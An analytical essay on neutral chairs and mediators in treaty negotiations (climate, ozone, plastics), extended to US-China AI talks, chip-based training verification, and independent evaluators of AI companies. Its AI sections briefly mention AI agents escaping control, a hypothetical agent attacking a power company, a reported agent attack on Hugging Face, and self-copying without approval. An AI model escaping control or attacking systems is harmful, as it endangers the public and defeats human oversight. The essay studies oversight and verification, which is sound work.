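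In Tallberg's account, this work gives chairs two advantages, which are that they know more than anyone else about what each government would accept and that they control procedure. Blavoukos and Bourantonis add a third, political capital, which comes from a chair's legitimacy and support. Tallberg expects chairs to use their advantages first to make a deal possible, and then to choose the deal they like best from those that could pass.

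Chairs have less room to pursue their own preferences under consensus than under majority voting, because they must satisfy everyone. Governments can also guard against this by electing a chair from a country with moderate or weak preferences, or by appointing two chairs who watch each other. Appointing an international official avoids favouring one country, but officials usually want to advance their organization's aims.

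Tallberg found support for this theory in the European Union, where governments took turns holding the presidency and used it both to reach agreements and to influence who gained from them. In one of the cases studied, France held the presidency during the treaty talks of 2000 and came out with as many votes as Germany, which had about 22 million more people. However, France could have vetoed the treaty whoever was in the chair, so its success does not show how much the presidency added.

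European governments could tolerate some self-interest in a chair because each expected a turn in the role. That reasoning does not apply to the annual climate conferences, where a country could wait nearly two centuries for its turn among 194.

Tallberg also sets out a rival view from sociology, in which chairs try to be impartial because people expect it of them. On this view, chairs persuade governments through the legitimacy of the office and lose that legitimacy if they abuse the office. The two views differ on what motivates chairs, but self-interested chairs who need governments to confide in them also have reason to look impartial.

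### How distrust can destroy a deal

Suppose three governments are negotiating pollution controls, rated from 0 (none) to 10 (a complete ban). The first wants weak controls and accepts any text from 0 to 6. The second accepts 3 to 8. The third wants strict controls and accepts 4 to 10. Only a text between 4 and 6 suits all three.

A neutral chair who knows these limits proposes 5, while one who favours strict controls proposes 6. Both texts pass, though 6 leaves the first government no better off than without a treaty. If two votes out of three were enough, anything from 3 to 8 would pass, and the chair who favours strict controls could propose 8. Consensus therefore limits how much a partisan chair can gain, as Tallberg argues.

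But the chair knows the limits only if the governments reveal them. Suppose the first government thinks the chair favours strict controls. It expects a text of 6, so it claims it cannot go above 4.5. The third government thinks the chair favours weak controls. It expects a text of 4, so it claims it cannot go below 5. A chair who believes both claims will conclude that no deal is possible.

| The chair's own preference | Do the governments trust the chair? | Highest text the first says it accepts | Lowest text the third says it accepts | Result |
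|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 6 | 4 | 5 passes |
| Strict controls | Yes | 6 | 4 | 6 passes |
| None | No | 4.5 | 5 | No text |
| Strict controls | No | 4.5 | 5 | No text |

So distrust of the chair destroys the deal here, whatever the chair really prefers. Both sides can think the same chair is against them, just as viewers on both sides thought the same Beirut news broadcasts were against them.

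Governments can gain by exaggerating their limits even when the chair is neutral. If a neutral chair proposes the midpoint of the reported limits, and the third government is honest, the first can move the text from 5 to 4.25 by claiming a limit of 4.5. If a partisan chair always proposes the strictest text that can pass, the same claim moves it from 6 to 4.5, which is twice as far.

A chair might also guess that both governments are exaggerating and propose 5 anyway. All three would be better off accepting, unless they have defended their false limits in public and cannot back down. So a chair who knows the governments well from other sources depends less on their trust.

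### Copenhagen and Cancún

Governments had set the December 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen as their deadline for a comprehensive agreement. On the second day of the conference, the Guardian published a leaked draft by the Danish hosts. Miller (2009), in *Tempers Rise over Danish Text at Climate Summit*, reports that Denmark had drawn up the 13-page document outside the United Nations framework. The UN's climate chief, Yvo de Boer, called it an informal paper that had circulated as a basis for discussion.

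Developing countries disagreed, and Lumumba Di-Aping, the Sudanese chairman of the Group of 77, said the text robbed them of their fair share of the atmosphere, according to Mail & Guardian's *Developing nations furious over climate text* (2009). Diplomats also complained that the hosts had pre-empted the negotiations, The Washington Times (2009) reported. That report mentions another draft, attributed to China. Governments expect a party to draft for its own side, but when a host does so in secret, they have reason to question its impartiality.

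Monheim (2015), in *The management of multilateral negotiations*, compares this conference with the one in Cancún, Mexico, a year later, using 55 interviews with negotiators, officials, organizers and observers. He found that Denmark had other problems besides the leaked text. The climate minister's team and the prime minister's office were rivals, and the climate minister's chief adviser resigned weeks before the conference. The prime minister, who took over as president for the final days, had little experience of such talks. On the last night he called for a vote and then told the delegates that he did not know "your rules".

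About 30 leaders negotiated the final deal, the Copenhagen Accord, while some 90 others were left out. The last session included only the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Several excluded governments objected to the accord because of how those countries had produced it, and the conference only "took note" of it.

Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, presided in Cancún. Her team courted governments that had felt neglected, including Venezuela, Nicaragua and Bolivia. It let any delegation join the small meetings and repeatedly said there would be "no Mexican text". On the last day she nevertheless released a compromise text and received a standing ovation. *What happened at Cancun* (Centre for Science and Environment, 2010) describes it as a draft "anchored by her country". The presidency was therefore closely involved in the text at both conferences, but in Cancún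 delegates had spent two weeks in open consultations before they saw it.

Espinosa then declared the agreements adopted over Bolivia's opposition, a more forceful step than any the Danes had managed. Dialogue Earth quotes a Colombian delegate as saying that "consensus does not mean one country has the right to veto". Raman, in *Cancun texts adopted, overriding Bolivia's objections*, takes the opposite view, that the conference adopted the texts without consensus. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2010) records Bolivia's reply that it had asked for an opportunity to discuss other parties' views. Most delegates let Espinosa make this ruling, which fits Monheim's argument that a trusted president has more room to act. Overruling Bolivia alone may also have been easier than overruling the several governments that had objected in Copenhagen.

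All of Monheim's interviewees said the process in Copenhagen was not transparent, and 97 percent called it exclusive. For Cancún, 76 percent called the process transparent and 87 percent inclusive, and 95 percent expressed support for Espinosa. But interviewees who knew which conference had failed may have remembered its management as worse than it seemed at the time. Monheim's findings also cover much more than neutrality. The Danes were divided and inexperienced as well as secretive, and better-organized hosts with the same secret draft might have done less damage.

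### Had the stakes changed?

A rival explanation is that Cancún was an easier conference. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that expectations were modest and that few anticipated a legally binding outcome. According to C2ES's *COP 16 Cancun*, governments formally adopted essential elements of the Copenhagen Accord and left open whether, when and in what form countries would take on binding commitments. By then, more than 140 countries had expressed support for the Accord.

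Monheim replies that interests and power hardly changed in the year between Copenhagen and Cancún. The large powers had also backed the compromise in Copenhagen, so their support alone cannot explain why the conference adopted it only in Cancún. *The 'power of process'* (2016) therefore attributes much of the difference to how the hosts and the United Nations managed the talks.

That is a good answer to the claim that the great powers had changed their minds, but not to the claim that the stakes were lower. A government might accept a modest package that it would have resisted as part of a comprehensive deal, even if its interests stayed the same. Monheim thinks the first conference's failure helped the second. Negotiators could build on the earlier text, and smaller countries feared another collapse would move climate talks to meetings of powerful countries.

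The management of the talks probably helps explain why governments adopted in 2010 much of what they had only noted in 2009. It explains much less about why Copenhagen failed to produce a comprehensive binding treaty, since Cancún did not produce one either. As Global Policy's *Book Review* of Monheim's longer study describes his argument, good management can decide the result when governments must reach consensus and their interests overlap only narrowly. In the example above, the parties had to find a text between 4 and 6. If the third government had refused anything below 7, no chair could have found a text that all of them would accept.

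Walker and Biedenkopf use 31 interviews to make a similar comparison between Copenhagen and the 2015 Paris conference. Near the end of the Paris talks, the French hosts held closed meetings and put forward their own compromise proposals. Delegates accepted methods from the French that they had rejected from the Danes. Walker and Biedenkopf attribute this to trust, which they say depends on whether delegates think the chair is competent, follows accepted principles such as impartiality, and wishes them well.

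This suggests that closed meetings and chairs' drafts are not harmful in themselves. But the comparison has the same weakness as Monheim's, because circumstances had changed. The United States and China had announced their climate targets together in 2014, and the Paris plan let each country set its own target. Walker and Biedenkopf accept that other factors mattered too, and call trust necessary but not sufficient.

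### Mostafa Tolba and the ozone layer

A chair can also succeed after openly taking a position. Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian microbiologist, ran the United Nations Environment Programme when governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Winfried Lang, an Austrian diplomat, chaired the formal sessions, while Tolba brought the heads of the main delegations together in small closed meetings and pressed them to agree on a common text.

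Tolba openly wanted strict controls. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted deep cuts in chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators. The European Community, whose members included major producers, at first wanted little more than a limit on production capacity. The protocol required industrialized countries to halve their consumption by the end of the century and gave developing countries ten more years to comply. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in Montreal, and every member of the United Nations later joined.

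Like the Danes, Tolba used closed meetings and informal drafts, but his meetings included the leading opponents of strict controls. They knew what he wanted and could allow for it. His position also resembled what Tallberg expects of international officials, who tend to side with the most ambitious parties because of their organizations' aims. The Europeans may have found his pressure easier to accept than similar pressure from a chair whose own country made competing products.

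It is hard to say how much Tolba contributed to the success. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and DuPont, the largest, had said in 1986 that it would support international limits. American politicians were threatening to restrict imports from countries that did not act. These conditions may have made a wider range of agreements possible than at the climate conferences. The case shows that an outsider with strong views can bring opponents together, but it does not show that his views helped.

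### The plastics treaty

In 2022, governments began negotiating a treaty to end plastic pollution and planned to finish in two years. They failed to agree in South Korea in 2024 and again in Geneva in August 2025. In Geneva the chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, offered a draft without limits on plastic production. Countries that wanted limits called it unacceptable, while several oil producers said it still crossed their red lines. The chair resigned later that year. Interplas Insights' *INC elects new Chair of Plastics Treaty Negotiations* reports that his leadership was frequently criticized for a lack of transparency, and that trust in the process had broken down among countries and observers.

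On 7 February 2026, delegates chose Julio Cordano, a Chilean diplomat, to replace him. They had to vote, and Cordano beat candidates from Senegal and Pakistan in a second round, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by the Bulgarian site Eurocom. Some campaigners saw the vote itself as a possible breakthrough, because the demand for consensus had long blocked progress.

Complaints about Cordano began before he had produced a text. His list of topics for a meeting in Nairobi in June and July did not include plastic production, and campaigners alleged that his scientific adviser had an industry background. In The New Indian Express' *Plastic production, chemicals remain on negotiating table, says INC Chair*, he replied that governments could raise any topic and that the adviser had no part in political decisions. Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers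 worry* reports that some supporters of a strong treaty also said they were being shut out of the informal talks.

Cordano then wrote an "aid to negotiations", an informal document with options for each part of the treaty. GAIA (2026), an alliance of environmental groups, told him in an open letter that the document did not bring governments closer to the treaty they had promised. Cordano told Packaging Insights (*UN Global Plastics Treaty*) that the contents were up to the member states and that it was not for him to comment on particular provisions. He was still optimistic after meetings in Bangkok in September, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026).

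The sharpest dispute is over an article on the treaty's scope that Cordano added. Delegates could use its wording to exclude from the treaty either the production of new plastic altogether or only the amount produced. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, published on 5 December, quotes one campaigner who calls the chair biased toward fossil fuel producers and another who says the document "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list". Cordano replied that everybody had to be able to accept the treaty in the end. An American industry group called the document a positive step but still opposes rules on chemicals.

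The requirement for consensus could make even a neutral chair look biased here. About 100 countries want the treaty to address growth in production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit. A text that everyone can sign has to satisfy the most reluctant governments, so it will disappoint the larger group whatever the chair prefers. But Cordano also chose to add the article on scope. Senegal's delegate, Cheikh Ndiaye Sylla, thinks the United Nations resolution that started the talks already defines the scope clearly enough.

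In KSL's report, the direct accusations of bias come from campaigners, who have no vote, but a chair needs the confidence of governments. The report does not show whether governments are now hiding from Cordano how far they would compromise. Campaigners can still make it harder for a sympathetic government to accept his text.

There may also be no deal that every side would accept. The European Union says it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste. If that is true, and the oil producers will refuse every limit on production, an agreement would need to go beyond waste without capping output, for example by requiring each country to report how much plastic it makes. Delegates planned to discuss Cordano's document in the second week of December, and formal negotiations are due to resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

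## Third parties in negotiations over AI risks

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading AI systems, and since 2024 their governments have occasionally talked about the dangers. Each worries that the other will use AI for cyberattacks or weapons, and both face the risk that a system will do serious damage without anyone ordering it to. Other countries have hosted these talks, and private groups have brought experts together, but no third party has openly mediated between the two governments.

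### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss technical risks and what they saw as China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by a senior diplomat for North American affairs, also protested against American restrictions on China's access to technology, including advanced chips. The two sides issued separate accounts and no joint statement.

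That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their published accounts. They probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither seems to have wanted to give that decision to a machine, and they set up no way to check compliance.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who argued that such talks would show Washington where China was advancing and where it was vulnerable. China has the same reason to want direct talks, though both governments also have a reason to reveal little in them.

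The first session took place in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the session, as they do the trade talks. Bessent said they had agreed on an emergency hotline. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that he hoped to negotiate protocols for the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by groups outside government.

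Trump and Xi confirmed the plan at the White House later that month. Washington called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The passages quoted from each side in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) otherwise match almost word for word. The two governments seem to have agreed on the text without an outside drafter by letting each keep its own name for AI. Beijing called direct dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

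China continued to object to American export controls. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) reports that He Lifeng's side expressed "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions in a call with Bessent and the American trade representative on 6 November. Four days later, Bessent said he expected the AI dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

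### What the November meetings produced

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

A US-Chinese agreement to keep military AI under human control would go well beyond the nuclear agreement of 2024, but the evidence for it is weaker. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included it. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no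 specific limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Trump's position is unclear. He said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

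It is unclear whether the second session of the official dialogue took place. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had promised one by November, and the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News wrote that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that it happened or what it produced. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January.

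### Unofficial talks

The closest thing to mediation so far involved companies and experts rather than governments. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization that works mainly in the Middle East, had convened two confidential meetings in Geneva the year before. Staff from the North American AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions. The American, British and Chinese governments knew about the meetings, which took place before American and Chinese officials held any formal talks with each other on AI. The participants could not commit their governments to anything.

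The Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Participants have discussed which military uses of AI should be off limits and produced a joint glossary. A glossary matters because two governments that promise "human control" can mean different things by it. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that in October 2026 experts at Brookings discussed practical ways to conduct the official dialogue.

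Scientists have gone further in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in Britain in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, a group including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

Each of these dialogues has Western and Chinese participants, and most have organizers with ties to one side or the other. None needed a neutral chair to get started. But the participants chose to talk to people they already respected, and they had no chips or weapons to give up.

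### Four possible third parties

Switzerland, Singapore, the United Nations and the Holy See have hosted talks on AI or tried to shape its rules. Neither the United States nor China seems to have asked any of them to mediate, so judgments about how well they would do it are inferred from other disputes.

Switzerland provided the venue for the 2024 talks, and American and Chinese negotiators returned to Geneva for trade talks in May 2025, so both governments evidently regard it as an acceptable place to meet. Switzerland also plans to host the international AI summit in 2027. None of this shows that either government would want Swiss diplomats to propose terms.

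Singapore has contributed more to the substance. In April 2025 it brought together researchers from leading American and Chinese companies and universities, among others. They produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities. The physicist Max Tegmark, who helped organize the meeting, told Wired that Singapore gets along well with both East and West. Because Singapore will not build very powerful AI itself, he said, it wants the countries likely to build it to talk to each other. Singapore therefore has a stake in agreement and little reason to care which country gets the better terms, which makes it close to neutral by Kydd's definition. The meeting shows that American and Chinese scientists will accept Singapore's invitation, but not that their governments would accept its mediation.

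In August 2025, the United Nations created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess evidence without recommending policies, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments discuss what to do. Both cover only non-military uses of AI. China has long called the United Nations the main channel for governing AI. The United States has rejected that idea, and in February 2026 it was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members. So although the United Nations has a stronger formal commitment to impartiality than any government, the United States might see UN involvement as a concession to China. The panel, which includes American and Chinese experts, could still be useful if both governments accept its findings.

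The Holy See has concentrated on ethics. In 2020 it launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which Microsoft and IBM signed, and in 2024 Pope Francis urged G7 leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons. But the Holy See recognizes Taiwan and has no diplomatic relations with Beijing, so it lacks the standing with China that it had with Argentina and Chile in the Beagle Channel dispute.

### Warnings and assurances

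If Kydd is right, a warning about one power's resolve is most credible when it comes from a friend of the power being warned. None of the four candidates is an obvious choice to give such a warning. An American ally such as Britain could more credibly tell Washington that China would retaliate against some step, if it had its own evidence.

A warning between the two countries has failed before. In early October 1950, Zhou Enlai, China's premier, told the Indian ambassador in Beijing, K. M. Panikkar, that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed into the North. India passed the message on. It was officially non-aligned, but President Truman later wrote that Panikkar had often "played the game of the Chinese Communists" and so was not an impartial observer. American troops went north, and China entered the war within weeks. Even a messenger whom Truman trusted could not have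 shown that Zhou meant the threat, because the messenger would only have been repeating what Zhou said.

Vouching raises a different problem, which the planned hotline illustrates. Suppose an AI agent running on Chinese computers attacks an American power company, and Washington thinks it equally likely that the Chinese government ordered the attack and that the agent escaped control. If Beijing uses the hotline to say it was an accident, Washington's estimate should not change, because Beijing would say the same if it had ordered the attack.

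Now suppose that outside inspectors examine the computer records, which point to the right answer 90 percent of the time, and report that it was an accident:

| Inspectors | Washington's confidence that it was an accident |
|---|---|
| None, only Beijing's message | 50% |
| Always report what the records show | 90% |
| Hide half of the records that point to Chinese orders | 63% |
| Always report an accident | 50% |

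If Washington will retaliate unless it is at least 75 percent confident that Beijing is innocent, only the honest inspectors can prevent retaliation. The inspectors who shield Beijing half the time cannot protect it even when it is innocent, because Washington discounts their true reports along with the false ones. The same would happen if the inspectors were honest but Washington believed they were shielding Beijing. Perceived neutrality therefore matters a great deal for this task, and it would also matter to Beijing if an American system attacked China.

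Singapore and Switzerland are plausible choices here because neither would want one power to deceive the other. They also expect to keep hosting diplomacy, so they have reputations to protect. But they may not meet Kydd's condition that a mediator must not be too afraid of conflict. Small trading countries would suffer badly from a confrontation between the United States and China, and might report that an incident was an accident to keep the peace, even if the records suggested otherwise.

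### Secrets, drafts and guarantees

A mediator's ability to keep information confidential is most useful when the parties are unsure of each other's strength. Two governments negotiating over AI risks are in this position, because neither can see exactly what the other's unreleased systems can do. A third party might hear both sides' test results in confidence and recommend a joint precaution without revealing who was ahead.

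A mediator would have to be very good at keeping secrets. Switzerland's reputation suffered in 2020, when journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened encryption machines to governments. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that the country's own intelligence service had known since 1993. Chinese officials would therefore have reason to hesitate before giving Swiss diplomats details of an advanced AI model. The mediator would also need good computer security, which would matter more than neutrality because both powers' spies would want whatever it stored.

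An outsider could more safely draft the technical definitions that the United States and China need. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement leaves "major military operation" undefined, and the hotline needs a definition of a serious incident. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, suggests that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system, which would also require definitions that both countries can apply. If American officials wrote them, Chinese officials might suspect a trap, and vice versa. A text from scientists in Singapore or on the United Nations panel would at least avoid that suspicion. The two countries can accept each other's drafts when the terms are general enough. In 2024 each supported the other's resolution on AI in the General Assembly, which adopted both.

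No candidate could guarantee an agreement, because none can punish the United States or China for breaking a promise. The candidates are also vulnerable to punishment by either country. In August 2025, for example, the United States put a 39 percent tariff on Swiss goods, which it later reduced. Some other countries have more leverage over AI because they control parts of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Netherlands has already restricted sales to China under American pressure, so China is unlikely to see it as an even-handed guarantor.

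### The case against a mediator

Mediators are often most useful to parties who are afraid to meet or do not recognize each other. The American and Chinese presidents have met three times in 2026 and plan to meet again. Bessent and He Lifeng know each other well from the trade talks, and can exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs or rare earths. A mediator for AI alone could not offer such exchanges, and adding one would increase the risk of leaks.

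A third party may also be unable to tell whether what it is told is true. The people who best understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them, mostly in the United States and China. An outside diplomat who relays a claim that a model has passed its safety tests gives the other side no more reason to believe it.

The two governments may disagree because their goals conflict, not because they misunderstand each other. Bessent has said that American laboratories need to keep their technological lead, and China wants an end to the restrictions that help preserve it. If no limit is acceptable to both governments, even a neutral and well-informed mediator would have nothing to propose.

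These objections make a mediator of the usual kind, who shuttles between capitals and proposes terms, unlikely to help much at present. They are weaker against a third party with a narrow technical job. Frequent meetings do not solve the problem with the hotline, which is that a message can be delivered easily but may not be believed. An inspector does not need leverage over either power, as long as each knows that the other will see an honest report of any violation.

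### Shared monitoring and paired inspectors

Researchers have proposed ways to check agreements on AI without exposing all of a developer's secrets. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) covers rules on training, in which a model learns from data using thousands of specialized chips. In his scheme, the chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained each model. Inspectors would then check that the fingerprints from a sample of chips match the declared training, partly by repeating small pieces of it. Governments would also track who owns large numbers of chips, so that nobody could train a model on a hidden supply.

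Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a secret training run used 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that had taken part.

Such a scheme would reduce the need to trust the inspectors' judgment, but both sides would have to trust the equipment. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied having built any. Beijing would probably object to American monitoring hardware too. Inspectors would also miss data centres that neither government had declared. As training methods improve, developers may need fewer chips to build a dangerous model.

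Private scientists have helped with a similar problem. Under a 1986 agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, placed seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The group was not neutral, since it campaigned for a test ban, but other experts could examine the data. The project showed that Soviet officials would allow monitoring on their territory, though the two governments still had to negotiate their own arrangements.

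Another option is to pair inspectors whom different sides trust. Argentina and Brazil did this without a neutral party in 1991, when they set up a joint nuclear agency in which inspectors from each country visit the other's facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency also checks both countries.

The Korean armistice of 1953 is a less encouraging example. The American-led command chose Sweden and Switzerland for the armistice's Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, and the North Koreans and Chinese chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. "Neutral" meant only that a country had sent no combat troops to Korea. The commission's inspectors were supposed to stop either side from bringing in additional weapons. The American-led command complained that the communist members obstructed inspections in the North, and in 1956 it ended inspections in the South. Inspectors may never agree on what they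 saw if they protect the side that chose them.

A paired arrangement for AI would work better if each inspector could publish separate findings and neither could block an inspection. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and has close links to American companies, could be one of the two inspectors. It is harder to think of a country with comparable expertise that Beijing trusts to the same degree. Pairs of scientists, like those who already meet in the unofficial dialogues, might be easier to find than pairs of states.

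### Calls for AI companies to slow down

Competing companies face a similar problem. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's view. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

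Bessent said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, Now Finance reports. He was discussing an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and said OpenAI's managers were responsible. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. As in Kydd's trust model, even a company that would keep a joint promise may refuse to make one if it doubts that its competitors would keep it.

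An evaluator inside each company could reduce those doubts. Alaga and Schuett proposed something close to this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses certain work, and other developers are told and pause related work too. They resume once they have met agreed safety conditions. In one version, a single auditor tests the models of all participating companies. That auditor would vouch for each company to the others, a larger role than the evaluators in Amodei's first step necessarily have.

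### Who pays the evaluators, and what they can see

A company that hires its own evaluator can also dismiss it. Suppose an evaluator earns a fifth of its income from one company and will lose that income if it reports a dangerous result. If it hides the result and someone finds out, it loses all its clients. Financially, it does better to be honest if the chance of exposure is above 20 percent. If the company provides half of its income, the chance has to be above 50 percent. There are few companies at the forefront of AI, so an evaluator that depends on their fees will often get a large share of its income from one of them, as in the second case.

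*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat which suggests that this problem is real and that better rules can reduce it. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit whatever the true level. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors assigned this way were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several rules together, so the result does not show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. Deciding whether an AI model is dangerous is also harder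 than repeating a measurement of smoke.

METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. Access can also make an evaluator look less independent. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it received confidential information about the model, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR published it. METR disclosed this and said that the review had not changed its conclusions. A competitor might still reasonably wonder what an evaluator would do if a company refused to approve a damaging report. But an evaluator that rejected all such conditions might not learn enough to vouch for any company.

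Past ties matter too. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and people with the skills to evaluate advanced models have often worked for a company that builds them. A rule against all such ties would leave few qualified evaluators. Mixed teams in which no member reports on a former employer seem more practical.

Companies can also test each other's models directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results. Neither company was neutral, but each had a reason to look for faults in the other's work. The arrangement probably works best for models that are already public, because companies will be less willing to show a competitor an unreleased model. Outside evaluators therefore have more to add when a model is unreleased.

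### Competition law

Competing companies may break the law if they agree to slow AI development. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit competition over exhaust-cleaning systems.

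The carmakers were holding back a technology that protected the public. AI companies would say they were holding back a dangerous one, and a court might treat them differently for that reason, but they could not count on it. Using a mediator would not solve the problem, because if the mediator carries each company's release plans to the others and they all adjust, a court may find that they have made an unlawful agreement through it. An evaluator who keeps commercial plans secret and reports only whether a model passed a safety test faces less legal risk.

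Each company can also admit evaluators on its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do, without agreeing with anyone on how fast to work. A binding commitment to pause together would be legally safer if a law required it, as in another version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. The American government can approve some voluntary agreements among companies under the Defense Production Act, and this approval gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims.

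That would make a joint pause depend on the government as the third party, and the government is not neutral about the pace of development. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times. Officials who hold that view are unlikely to approve a pause that Chinese developers could ignore, unless the officials could check what those developers were doing.
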